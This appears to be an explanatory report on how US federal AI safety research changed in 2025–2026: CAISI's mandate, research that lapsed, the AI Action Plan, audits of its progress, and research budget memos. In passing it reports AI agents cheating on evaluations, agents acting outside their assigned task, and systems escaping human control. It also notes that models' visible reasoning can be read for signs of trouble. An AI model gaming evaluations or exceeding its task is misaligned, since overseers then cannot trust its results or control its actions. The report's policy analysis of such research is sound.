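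The record supports Carson on testing and on relations with companies. NIST treated the two bodies as one institution. In its March 2026 presentation, it credited CAISI with establishing TRAINS and with the January 2025 experiments on agent hijacking, though AISI did both under Biden. The case for continuity in staff is weaker. The March 2025 firings spared technical employees, but Kelly had gone and hundreds of others left NIST during the year.

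Critics saw a change of mission. An essay in Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy, described the renaming as a pivot from a vision of AI governance that emphasized long-term risks and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. The table supports much of this argument. Lutnick removed the science of AI safety as a goal and gave CAISI several tasks that AISI had never had, most of them about foreign competitors.

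However, the contrast with 2024 is less sharp than the essay suggests. Biden's memorandum also described testing as essential to "preserving United States AI leadership". And AISI had published no evaluation of harms to civil rights, so the critics were defending work AISI had been assigned more than research it was already doing. The British government made a similar choice in February 2025, when it renamed its own institute and told it to stop working on bias.

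Another critic in Tech Policy Press argued that CAISI sought "capture" rather than collaboration with other countries, but conceded that the old institute had also served American dominance. Lutnick's instructions on foreign regulation and standards lend that argument some support. But CAISI did not stop working with other governments altogether, since NIST still listed an agreement with the UK AI Security Institute in March 2026.

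CAISI inherited AISI's testing program, but Lutnick changed the program's purpose and the risks it had to cover. The most important change for safety research was that he left out tests of whether models could carry out malicious behavior on their own, six weeks after AISI's deadline for pursuing them. CAISI did not drop the subject entirely, and later published research on AI agents that cheat on evaluations to get higher scores.

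## Which lines of research lost federal support after January 2025?

Research on bias, labeling AI-generated content, and harms to individual rights lost the most federal support after January 2025. The Trump administration formally cancelled little of it. More often, officials withdrew an instruction or omitted a topic from the next instruction, and the work lapsed. Some research continued under a new name, and one task passed to a different group of agencies.

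### The research tasks in Order 14110

NIST had delivered much of the work required by Executive Order 14110 before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The products Locascio listed in October 2024 included guidance on protecting training data and a plan for international work on AI standards. Companies followed these documents voluntarily, so they could still use them without the order. Unfinished tasks and anything that depended on the order's power over companies were more vulnerable.

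| Task under Order 14110 | Progress by January 2025 | What happened afterward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI companion to the risk framework | Published in July 2024 | NIST still listed it in June 2026 | Kept |
| Plan for international work on AI standards | Published in 2024 | NIST now aims for US dominance in AI standards | Continued with a new goal |
| Guidance on misuse of powerful models | Second draft | No final version by December 2025 | Left to lapse |
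| Ways to label and detect AI-generated content | Final report in November 2024 | NIST dropped labeling from its consortium's work but kept some work on detection | Partly left to lapse |
| Red-team results from AI companies | Mandatory under the order | Trump revoked the requirement, then sought voluntary disclosure in June 2026 | Cancelled, then moved to other agencies in a weaker form |

The clearest cancellation is the requirement in Biden's order that AI companies give their test results to the Commerce Department. Trump returned to the subject in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, agencies including the Treasury, the NSA and NIST had until 1 August 2026 to develop a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models.

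In its AI Action Plan, the White House objected that Biden's Order 14110 "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" (unofficial copy in AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Trump opened Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*) by taking credit for removing "bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers and researchers. That complaint fits the reporting requirement but not NIST's guidance, which companies were free to ignore. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the new order resemble those in Biden's, which suggests that the administration objected more to compulsion than to the work itself.

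Technical research on security kept its federal support better than other lines of research. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a new draft of its catalog of attacks on machine-learning systems, whose first edition dates from January 2024 (NIST, 2026). Officials continued this work under a new name. The draft uses the term "super intelligence" for AI and gives more attention to attacks on AI agents.

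### Bias and fairness

Researchers measure fairness by checking whether an AI system makes more mistakes about one group of people than another, or treats one group worse. NIST tested face recognition software this way in 2019 and warned that errors could lead to false accusations. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites that study in its analysis of Order 14409.

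In 2024, NIST's risk framework, AISI's consortium and Biden's national security memorandum all included fairness or civil rights. By June 2025, NIST had removed fairness from the consortium agreement and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had left civil rights out of CAISI's mandate. NSF also terminated university grants on related subjects.

Officials kept the word "bias" but used it to mean ideological slant. The new consortium agreement prioritized reducing "ideological bias", and the White House told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points. CAISI then published such an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, according to NIST. This kind of test could show that a chatbot avoids questions about Tiananmen Square, but not whether a bank's software rejects more Black applicants than white applicants with the same finances.

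The White House argued in the Action Plan that AI bought by the government should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". In April 2025, Trump had also ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact, meaning harm that falls more heavily on one group, even if unintended. He argued that these rules push employers to take race into account.

The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation replies that disparate impact has been documented in algorithms for lending, hiring and health care, all of which Order 14409 leaves out. This reply is strongest as a defense of measuring disparities, because people who reasonably disagree about how large a gap between groups the law should tolerate still need to know how large the gap is.

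The administration let this research lapse without banning it. In the Action Plan, the White House told NIST to help agencies test their AI systems "for compliance with existing law", which still prohibits discrimination in lending and hiring. Agencies could therefore test for discrimination, though Trump's April 2025 order gives them little encouragement to do so.

### The revision of the AI Risk Management Framework

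In the Action Plan, the White House also told NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. The instruction is in a section on free speech and American values, where the White House argued that government policy should not interfere with free expression in AI.

NIST was still working on the revision in August 2026, more than a year later. In March, it had listed the revised framework among its future projects. In June, NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* carried a notice that the text "is being revised", and in August a similar notice appeared above the online copy of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Organizations that used the framework therefore still had to use the 2023 text.

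NIST could interpret the instruction narrowly or broadly. Under a narrow reading, it would delete a few passages, such as a recommendation that organizations prioritize workforce diversity when managing AI risks. It could keep fairness as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, because fairness is not on the White House's list. Under a broad reading, NIST might also remove fairness and the statements that AI can harm the environment or produce inequitable outcomes.

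The White House's instruction did not mention the July 2024 companion on generative AI, but applying the instruction to it would remove more material, because the companion treats false information, harmful bias and environmental damage as separate risks.

NIST itself made the case for keeping this material in 2023, when it argued in the framework that AI risks depend partly on how people use a system and on the society around it. It warned that without proper controls, AI can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes". The framework is voluntary, so a company can keep testing for misinformation whatever NIST deletes. But if the company bases its own checklist on the framework, it may eventually drop the risks that NIST removes.

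In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a version of the framework aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The note's title still includes "trustworthy AI".

### AI-generated content

Researchers have two main ways to help people recognize AI-generated content. With labeling, the company that runs an image generator adds a watermark or a record of origin to each image it produces. With detection, an analyst looks for signs that a machine made an unlabeled image. A label can help everyone who sees the image, but only if the company cooperates and nobody removes the label.

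AISI published a final report on reducing the risks of such content in November 2024. The same month, governments and private donors pledged more than $11 million for research on the subject. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists the pledges:

| Donor | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States, through USAID | $3.8 million for fiscal year 2025 |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
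| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | About $1.4 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and charities | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

These pledges total about $11.3 million, counting only one year of the Korean and Australian money. The US figure of $3.8 million overstates the American contribution to research on AI-generated content, because USAID, the foreign aid agency, meant the money for safe AI in its partner countries more generally, and this research was only one of the uses.

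The Trump administration froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and closed USAID as an independent agency that July. It is unclear whether any of the $3.8 million reached researchers. In March 2025, NIST also dropped labeling content and tracking its origin from its consortium's work.

Work on detection continued, mostly for use in court. In the Action Plan, the White House asked NIST to consider turning its deepfake evaluation program, Guardians of Forensic Evidence, into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark. NIST says forensic examiners lack standard US guidelines for judging whether a recording is genuine and have limited trust in existing tools. The agency planned to form a pilot group of forensic experts in early 2026, consult Secret Service specialists, and release a first kit of tools, data and tests in September. Its separate GenAI program covers deepfakes and AI-generated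 text, images, video and code.

The administration's concern about free speech may explain why detection fared better than labeling. A label can affect how the public judges a post before anyone has shown the post to be deceptive, while a forensic examiner usually studies a recording already in dispute.

NIST argued for broader research in 2024 because AI-generated content makes it easier to commit fraud, impersonate people and produce child sexual abuse material. A courtroom benchmark does little against the fraud, because someone who gets a call in a relative's cloned voice asking for money has to decide what to do without a forensic examiner.

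### Harms to individual rights and society

AISI's 2024 plan covered harms to individual rights, but AISI never published an evaluation of them. Another part of NIST did work closer to the subject through Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a program begun in 2024 that studies what happens when people use an AI system as well as how the underlying model performs.

Lutnick's instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks" made some sense for societal harms. A tester can count the servers that a model breaks into, but would struggle to show how much chatbots have changed public trust in elections. The argument is weaker for harms to individuals, such as wrongly denied benefits, which an agency can count from its own records.

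CAISI let its assignment on rights lapse, but ARIA was still running in March 2026. In August 2026, NIST also published a draft of the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a method for organizations that want to design their own evaluations. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it has four stages and produces an assessment suited to the organization's objectives. A city could use it to check whether a benefits chatbot gives worse answers to people who write poor English, but the city would have to choose that objective itself because NIST leaves the choice of harms to the user.

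NIST also took up accidental harm in the incident-response work that the Action Plan had requested. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* points out that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions. NIST is considering guidance on such failures as well as on cyberattacks. It also plans voluntary principles for cases in which a highly capable agent acts outside its assigned task during training or evaluation. This plan brings back part of the work on autonomous systems that Lutnick left out in 2025.

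### The international network of AI safety institutes

The United States was the first chair of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The network said in its mission statement that its members would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

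Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had already led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it made things up when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. This was useful for the network to know, because two governments could disagree about a model's risks just from having tested it differently.

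At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes continued its joint tests that year, including one on AI agents.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the UK government announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took the new role of network coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) noted the removal of "safety" from the name, but UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) still listed the United States as a member.

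The British announcement attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The narrower focus also suited the Trump administration, because Lutnick had told CAISI to resist burdensome foreign regulation. Other governments could more easily base regulations on a network's proposed solutions than on its advice about how to run a test.

The United States lost its leadership role in the network but did not leave. The critic in Tech Policy Press who accused CAISI of seeking "capture" instead of collaboration could cite that loss. The network continued, and it later met in Seoul and produced a document on good practice in evaluations, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

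## What safety research did the 2025 AI Action Plan ask for?

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked agencies to find out why AI models behave as they do, improve the methods for testing them, and check whether the most capable ones could help with cyberattacks or weapons. It argued that the armed forces could use AI more fully if they could predict what it would do. The plan set no budgets or deadlines for the safety research it recommended. By late August 2026, agencies had completed a public output for only 7 of the plan's 103 recommendations across all subjects, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

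### The recommendations

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) never uses the phrase "AI safety", so the relevant research is under other headings. The table covers six parts of the plan. The White House recommended these actions but did not order them, as Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* noted on the day the plan was released.

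| Part of the plan | Recommendation | Lead | Partners | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science of AI | Invest in research on new approaches that make AI more capable | None named | None named | Research |
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Run a technology program on all three | DARPA | CAISI, NSF | Research |
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Make them priorities in the next Strategic Plan | OSTP | None named | Guidance |
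| Interpretability, control and robustness | Hold hackathons to test AI systems | Shared | Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments, CAISI, NSF, universities | Coordination |
| Evaluations | Publish guidelines for agencies that test their own AI | NIST, including CAISI | None named | Guidance |
| Evaluations | Develop the science of measuring AI | NIST, Energy Department, NSF | Other science agencies | Research |
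| Evaluations | Hold meetings at least twice a year | CAISI | Agencies and researchers | Coordination |
| Evaluations | Build testbeds for trying out AI in real settings | Energy Department, NSF | Teams from many industries | Research |
| Evaluations | Convene the NIST consortium to develop new measurements | Commerce Department | Consortium members | Coordination |
| Frontier models | Test them for national security risks | CAISI | Developers, agencies with weapons and cyber expertise | Research |
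| Frontier models | Test adversaries' AI for security flaws, backdoors and malign influence | CAISI | National security agencies | Research |
| Frontier models and biosecurity | Build and update national security evaluations | Shared | CAISI, national security agencies, research institutions | Research |
| Frontier models | Recruit leading AI researchers | Shared | NIST, CAISI, Defense and Energy Departments, intelligence agencies | Hiring |
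| Secure-by-design AI | Refine the Defense Department's Responsible AI and Generative AI guides | Defense Department | NIST, Director of National Intelligence | Guidance |
| Secure-by-design AI | Publish an AI assurance standard for intelligence agencies | Director of National Intelligence | Defense Department, CAISI | Guidance |
| Biosecurity | Make federally funded institutions use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers | None named | None named | Requirement |
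| Biosecurity | Help DNA suppliers share data on suspicious customers | OSTP | Government and industry | Coordination |

CAISI has a role in nine of these 17 recommendations, more than any other body. Seven of the 17 are for research, and one of those is about making AI more capable. The other ten are mostly for agencies to write guidance or work together.

The White House wanted academics to take part in a hackathon to test AI systems for security flaws, transparency, effectiveness and "use control". In a hackathon, an agency invites outsiders to attack its systems and report what they find. The Defense Department had used this method since its "Hack the Pentagon" competition began in the last year of the Obama administration.

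The White House hoped that evaluations would eventually help regulators apply existing law to AI. A bank regulator, for example, might accept a test result as evidence that a lending model works as the bank claims. The plan asks regulators only to "explore" this, and none of its recommendations would require companies to test their models.

The White House also argued that risks found in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. If CAISI finds that an American model can break into the software that runs a water plant, the government can start protecting water plants before a foreign model can do the same. This reasoning depends on the United States staying ahead, since testing American models gives no early warning of a capability that a Chinese developer achieves first.

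### The argument for interpretability

The White House argued that breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness would let the United States use AI more fully in national security. It said that experts understand in general how large language models work, but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". This makes models hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defense or anywhere else that lives are at stake.

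Suppose an army has a model that finds missile launchers in satellite images, and that it did well on desert images. Nobody knows whether it recognizes the launchers or the tire tracks leading to them. If an enemy parks its launchers on paved roads, the model may miss them all. An interpretability researcher who found that the model relied on the tracks could warn the army before that happened.

The weakest step in the White House's argument is the one from explanation to prediction. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they knew from experience what it would do. Engineers can likewise learn a lot about a model by testing it many times. But testing is a good guide only if later conditions resemble the tests, and in war an enemy has every reason to change those conditions. The argument is therefore stronger for military uses than for uses such as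 sorting mail.

Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, welcomed the recommendations in the center's *Noteworthy* (2025). He thought national security agencies should use their purchasing to create demand for interpretable, controllable and robust systems. A developer might spend more on interpretability if it expected to lose a Pentagon contract otherwise.

### How the reasoning differed from 2024

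The Biden administration gave a broader set of reasons. In October 2024, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) described Executive Order 14110 as a way to manage AI's safety and security risks, advance equity and civil rights, and protect privacy, consumers and workers. It also mentioned innovation and American leadership.

Both administrations agreed that people get more from AI when they can rely on it. AISI's first principle in 2024 was that beneficial AI depends on safety, and the 2025 plan made a similar argument about military use.

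The administrations differed over whom the research should serve. Biden's officials wanted to protect the public from harm, including harm from systems that worked as their owners intended. Trump's officials were more concerned with people who needed to depend on AI, such as a commander or an intelligence analyst. The 2024 reasons for research would justify studying a hiring model that rejects every applicant over 50, but the Action Plan's reasons would not, because such a model is perfectly predictable.

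Biden's order also gave agencies tasks with deadlines, so outsiders could check whether an agency had finished on time. They cannot do this for the safety recommendations in Trump's 2025 plan, which have no deadlines. Biden's White House reported that agencies had completed more than one hundred of the tasks on schedule within a year. This was the administration's own count, and many of the tasks were reports or guidelines, so it does not show that the order achieved more than the plan.

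### How the Wilson Center measured progress

The Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, audited the plan's recommendations as they stood on 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The audit gave credit only for progress that the public could verify. Most of its evidence was documents such as guidance, requests for information, calls for proposals and program announcements. The Wilson Center acknowledged that agencies scored best where they could satisfy a recommendation by publishing something. The audit could therefore count a recommendation as complete even if nobody used the guide an agency published.

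Some of the work on the 33 unverifiable recommendations may be secret, so they are not necessarily failures. For example, intelligence agencies could finish their assurance standard and share it only with staff who have clearances. The percentages are approximate because the total depends on how one separates the recommendations. ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 3* (2025) gives the total as "more than 90".

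### Progress on the safety recommendations

Model testing had advanced further than most of the safety work. By the cutoff, CAISI had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and, with the UK AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center found no public evidence that agencies used the results when buying AI or protecting infrastructure. It suggested that the AI industry's confusion about the value of benchmarks could explain this. Another possible reason is that the White House asked CAISI to run the tests without asking any agency to act on the results.

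NSF had funded testbeds in fields including agriculture, transportation and disaster response. AI Forge, DARPA's interpretability program, still had no active projects.

Biosecurity had advanced the least. Companies make DNA to order, and a careful supplier checks whether a requested sequence belongs to a dangerous virus and whether the customer is genuine. Since 2024, a federal framework has required federally funded life-science researchers to buy from suppliers that attest to such checks. The White House wanted enforcement rather than attestation alone, because a supplier can attest to screening that it does badly. The Wilson Center found no government-wide replacement for the 2024 rules. It also found no system set up by OSTP for suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers, so a person turned away by one company could still try another.

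The White House asked the Defense Department to keep refining its Responsible AI guides, which date from the Biden administration. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the department's 64 planned responsible AI efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February, and officials did not expect to fill the rest during a reorganization. A council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

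GAO also surveyed officials on 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring is worrying because without monitoring, an operator might not notice that a model had begun to fail under new conditions.

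The recommendation to recruit leading AI researchers was also harder to carry out because NIST, one of the agencies meant to hire them, shrank by 17% in 2025.

### What outside experts praised and found missing

Outside groups that disagreed with much else in the plan liked the research on interpretability. The Federation of American Scientists' *What’s Progress and What’s Not in the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* calls it "a promising step". Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) praised the DARPA program but wanted it to include problems that companies neglect, such as how AI agents behave when they interact. One of them also saw an urgent need for DARPA to fund research on securing AI hardware and its supply chain.

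Critics worried most often that agencies would lack the means to carry out the plan. The Federation of American Scientists warned that it would "remain aspirational without funding, proper staffing, and clear timelines", and pointed to deep cuts across the government. IAPS noted that the White House mentioned CAISI 17 times, although Congress had neither established the center in law nor guaranteed its resources. Four months later, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told ETO that CAISI might struggle to do everything assigned to it. The GAO findings suggest that these critics were right about staffing, at least at the Defense Department.

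Jenny Marron of IAPS noted that the three executive orders released with the plan all promoted AI development, and asked whether the security recommendations would get orders too. Trump later issued two national security memoranda, on access to advanced models and on cloud security, and in June 2026 he signed Order 14409. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged the plan's emphasis on national security prescient but wrote that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had since moved away from the plan.

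IAPS also found that the plan included little on transparency from American developers. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the government might not know what that model can do. Oscar Delaney, an IAPS researcher, suggested legal protection for employees who report dangers. The White House had asked CAISI to test models in partnership with developers, but under that arrangement CAISI sees only what a company agrees to show it.

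Two other IAPS researchers, Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien, argued that by concentrating on the race with China, the White House had played down the danger to both countries of powerful AI systems operating outside anyone's control. This criticism is largely fair. Research on AI control could help with this danger, but the White House did not name it among the risks of frontier models. Guest and O'Brien proposed that the two governments might agree to preserve features that make current systems easier to supervise, such as the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, which a person can read for signs of trouble.

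The Federation of American Scientists objected most strongly to the plan's treatment of bias, which it called a proven and measurable problem. It thought removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's risk framework would leave people exposed to unfair systems in health care, housing and hiring. It also objected to removing references to climate change, arguing that large AI systems' growing demand for resources affects the environment. The federation had asked the government to favor interpretable AI when buying systems for high-stakes uses. The White House instead proposed to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", a standard the federation considered too vague.

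In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Nonnecke praised the work on interpretability and frontier risks and likened the proposed system of evaluations to the Food and Drug Administration's drug approval process. That comparison is too generous, because CAISI, unlike the FDA, cannot keep a product off the market.

Nonnecke objected mainly to political conditions in the plan. She shared the concern about "objective" models and feared that a vague standard could exclude developers for having legitimate ethical safeguards. She also opposed letting the White House budget office limit states' AI funding based on their AI laws, because a state could lose money for requiring more transparency or safety than the federal government does.

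## What happened to the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan?

OSTP asked for comments on a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan in April 2025, but there was no public sign of the finished plan by December 2026. President Biden's May 2023 version was apparently still the latest edition. The White House set research priorities through other documents, mainly the yearly budget memos. The September 2025 memo included interpretability and robustness, but the next one left them out.

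### What the plan does

The Strategic Plan lists the kinds of AI research that the federal government should support over several years. It provides no money and does not bind companies. Agencies use it mostly to justify their choices. An NSF official who wants to start a program on testing medical AI, for instance, can tell OMB that it carries out one of the plan's strategies. The yearly budget memo serves a similar purpose, but only for one budget.

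The plan began under President Obama in 2016, and the Trump and Biden administrations updated it in 2019 and 2023. FedScoop's *White House seeks input to revise national AI research and development plan* reports that each update mostly kept and expanded the original list of strategies, and that Biden's officials found the eight they inherited still broadly valid. ITIF's *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025), from a technology policy think tank in Washington, describes the plan as having "always reflected the priorities of the administration", which suggests larger changes to the strategies than these.

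The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 requires the plan to be updated at least every three years. Akin Gump's *National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2023) dates the last update to 23 May 2023, so the next was due by May 2026.

The 2023 update has nine strategies. Seven date from 2016, the Trump administration added one on public-private partnerships in 2019, and the Biden administration added one on international collaboration in 2023.

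1. Make long-term investments in fundamental and responsible AI research.
2. Develop effective methods for people and AI to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI.
4. Ensure the safety and security of AI systems.
5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing AI.
6. Measure and evaluate AI systems through standards and benchmarks.
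7. Better understand what workforce AI research needs.
8. Expand public-private partnerships.
9. Establish a principled and coordinated approach to international collaboration.

The strategy on ethical, legal and societal implications covers fairness, privacy, accountability and explainability, the last of which overlaps heavily with interpretability. In 2023, a researcher studying why a model had refused someone a loan could therefore present the work as protecting that person's rights. In 2025, the White House promoted much the same research as a way to make AI dependable enough for the armed forces.

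The safety and security strategy calls for research on designing reliable systems, protecting them from attack, and testing, validating and verifying them. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does the job people need. For example, engineers might verify that a hospital's AI never recommends more than the maximum drug dose in its specification, but patients could still get the wrong dose if the specification left out kidney disease.

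The strategy on measurement and evaluation calls for standards and benchmarks, so that different people can test a system and compare results. Frontier AI still had no standard metrics when AISI published its plan a year later.

### The request to rewrite it

On 29 April 2025, OSTP asked the public how "the previous administration's" plan could be "rewritten" to secure America's position as the world leader in AI. The wording makes the plan sound more like Biden's work than it was. Eight of its nine strategies, including all three on ethics, safety and evaluation, were already in the edition that Trump's first administration published in 2019.

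The Federal Register notice invited people to identify research that the government should prioritize over the next three to five years, especially work that industry was unlikely to do, and to suggest new kinds of partnership with companies and universities. It listed 12 sample areas, of which the closest to safety were "AI standards, security and reliability" and systems capable of "robustness in dynamic environments". The notice did not mention safety, interpretability or ethics, although respondents could raise subjects that were not listed.

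The public had a month to reply, in no more than ten pages and preferably two. Regulations.gov, the government's public comment website, received 350 responses. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request, then published the remaining 333 on 11 June (NITRD, *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, 2025). OSTP also promised to consider the comments it had already received on the AI Action Plan, which FedScoop put at more than 10,000.

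ITIF, one of the respondents, wanted "unlocking AI" to be the guiding goal of federal research and asked the government to prioritize work that connects a system's technical design to its performance. ITIF focused on getting more benefit from AI, but the second proposal could also help safety researchers. Research on how design choices affect behavior could help developers determine whether a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will keep refusing them in a long conversation or after a later round of training.

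OSTP called the edition it was preparing the "2025" plan and said it would align the document with the AI Action Plan. Under the Action Plan, published in July 2025, OSTP was to make interpretability, control and robustness priorities in the new edition. This would have filled the largest gap in the April notice. It would also have given those fields a place in a multi-year plan, which matters because the budget memos can change every summer.

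### The plan OSTP still owed in August 2026

More than a year later, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP still owed an "AI plan". Stan expected the plan to settle whether the government would treat open-weight AI (models that anyone can download and run) as a research priority. This was almost certainly the Strategic Plan. According to AGORA's copy, the Action Plan called for a new Strategic Plan in its recommendations on open models, just after those on giving researchers more computing power, and put OSTP in charge of it. Other agencies were responsible for the other AI document due that summer, the voluntary framework under Order 14409.

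It is possible that OSTP released an edition later in 2026 under a title that uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

OSTP has given no public explanation for the delay. It may have decided that the Action Plan and the budget memos made a separate research plan less urgent. It continued to produce other research policy. In April 2025, OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, said he wanted to use prizes, fast grants and advance market commitments (promises to buy a technology once someone has developed it). All three appeared in the budget memo he signed in July 2026.

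Agencies can still fund safety research during the delay, but an official who wants to start a program has less federal policy to cite in support of it. The 2023 edition supports the work, but it comes from the Biden administration, whose AI policy President Trump has rejected. The Action Plan also supports it, though mainly through a program led by DARPA.

### The budget memos for 2027 and 2028

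Vought and Kratsios gave agencies the clearest support for this research in their September 2025 memo for fiscal year 2027. They listed "steerability" alongside interpretability and controllability but did not define it. The term usually refers to whether people can direct a system's behavior. A customer service chatbot that ignores its instructions to be brief is hard to steer, even if its operator can switch it off.

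Evaluation appears lower down, under "additional priorities", with reliability, accuracy and robustness as examples of what to measure. The paragraph on AI does not use the word "safety" and presents all of this research as a way to keep America ahead in AI.

The memo for fiscal year 2028, which Kratsios and Vought issued on 21 July 2026, is about twice as long and focuses much more on how the government funds science. It was an annex to *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report on reforming American research, according to the White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026).

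| Subject | Memo for fiscal year 2027 | Memo for fiscal year 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim for AI | New AI methods and computing architectures | Use AI to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade |
| Interpretability and controllability | Area of emphasis | Not mentioned |
| Adversarial robustness | Area of emphasis | Not mentioned |
| Methods for evaluating AI | Additional priority | Not mentioned |
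| Screening for dangerous biological products | Priority | Not mentioned |
| AI for scientific discovery | One of several applied priorities | Central priority |

In the 2027 memo's section on health, Vought and Kratsios asked for research on "function-based screening", which tries to predict what a piece of DNA, a protein or a chemical would do, and for ways to check how accurate such screening is. A DNA supplier that only compares orders with a list of known viruses could miss an unlisted sequence that produces the same toxin as a listed one. This research would have helped to carry out the stricter supplier screening requested in the Action Plan.

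The memo's principle of leaving well-funded subfields of AI to private investors is reasonable. It might explain why Kratsios and Vought left out interpretability, since leading AI companies employ their own interpretability researchers. But companies have less reason to pay for some kinds of safety research than others. A developer gains much more from learning why its own chatbot gives bad advice than from publishing a method its competitors can use, or from studying how a military system fails when an enemy interferes with its sensors. The principle is therefore a better reason to choose safety projects carefully than to drop safety research.

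The omission is also awkward because Kratsios and Vought want agencies to invest in automated laboratories where AI systems propose hypotheses, run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. In a chemistry laboratory, such a system might misread a sensor and plan a week of experiments around the error, or choose a reaction that gives off a toxic gas. Preventing such failures will require research that the memo does not ask agencies to fund.

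Some AI safety research could still fit the memo's priorities. The memo favors foundational mathematics and computer science, including the mathematics of control and uncertainty quantification (estimating how far off a prediction might be). It mentions verification, though for fusion energy, manufacturing and space systems. It also calls for robots capable of "reliable operation in real-world environments", which would be hard to achieve without extensive testing. A project to prove that a robot arm will never strike a worker could probably fit under one of these headings, but a study of whether a language model hides its intentions would be harder to place.

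Some of the funding reforms could also help. Kratsios and Vought want more grants that last five years or longer, and small "fast grants" that agencies approve in under a month. Fast grants would suit research on AI models, because a model may be out of date by the time an ordinary review ends. Agencies are also supposed to compare their grants with the unsolved problems in their fields and look for neglected problems. An agency that did this honestly for AI might well make safety a priority again.

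Every agency with at least $3 billion for research in fiscal year 2026 had 90 days, until 19 October 2026, to send OSTP and OMB a plan for carrying out these reforms. Research topics were instead to be chosen through the usual budget process, and fiscal year 2028 does not begin until October 2027, so the memo did not cancel any safety research already under way. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) warned that the memo and the report together could disrupt which scientists and projects the government funds.

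### The national security strategy of August 2026

The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) came out a month after the second memo. OSTP wrote it because the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires a science strategy after each new National Security Strategy, and President Trump had issued one in 2025. The memo sets budget priorities, and the strategy gives agencies more detailed guidance on organizing research for national security.

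AI and autonomy is one of three priorities for American battlefield dominance, along with undersea and space technology. The aim is a "competitive advantage" in military and other national security uses of AI. The passage on battlefield technology directs agencies to lead in developing and applying AI, but does not call on them to provide evidence that the systems work as intended.

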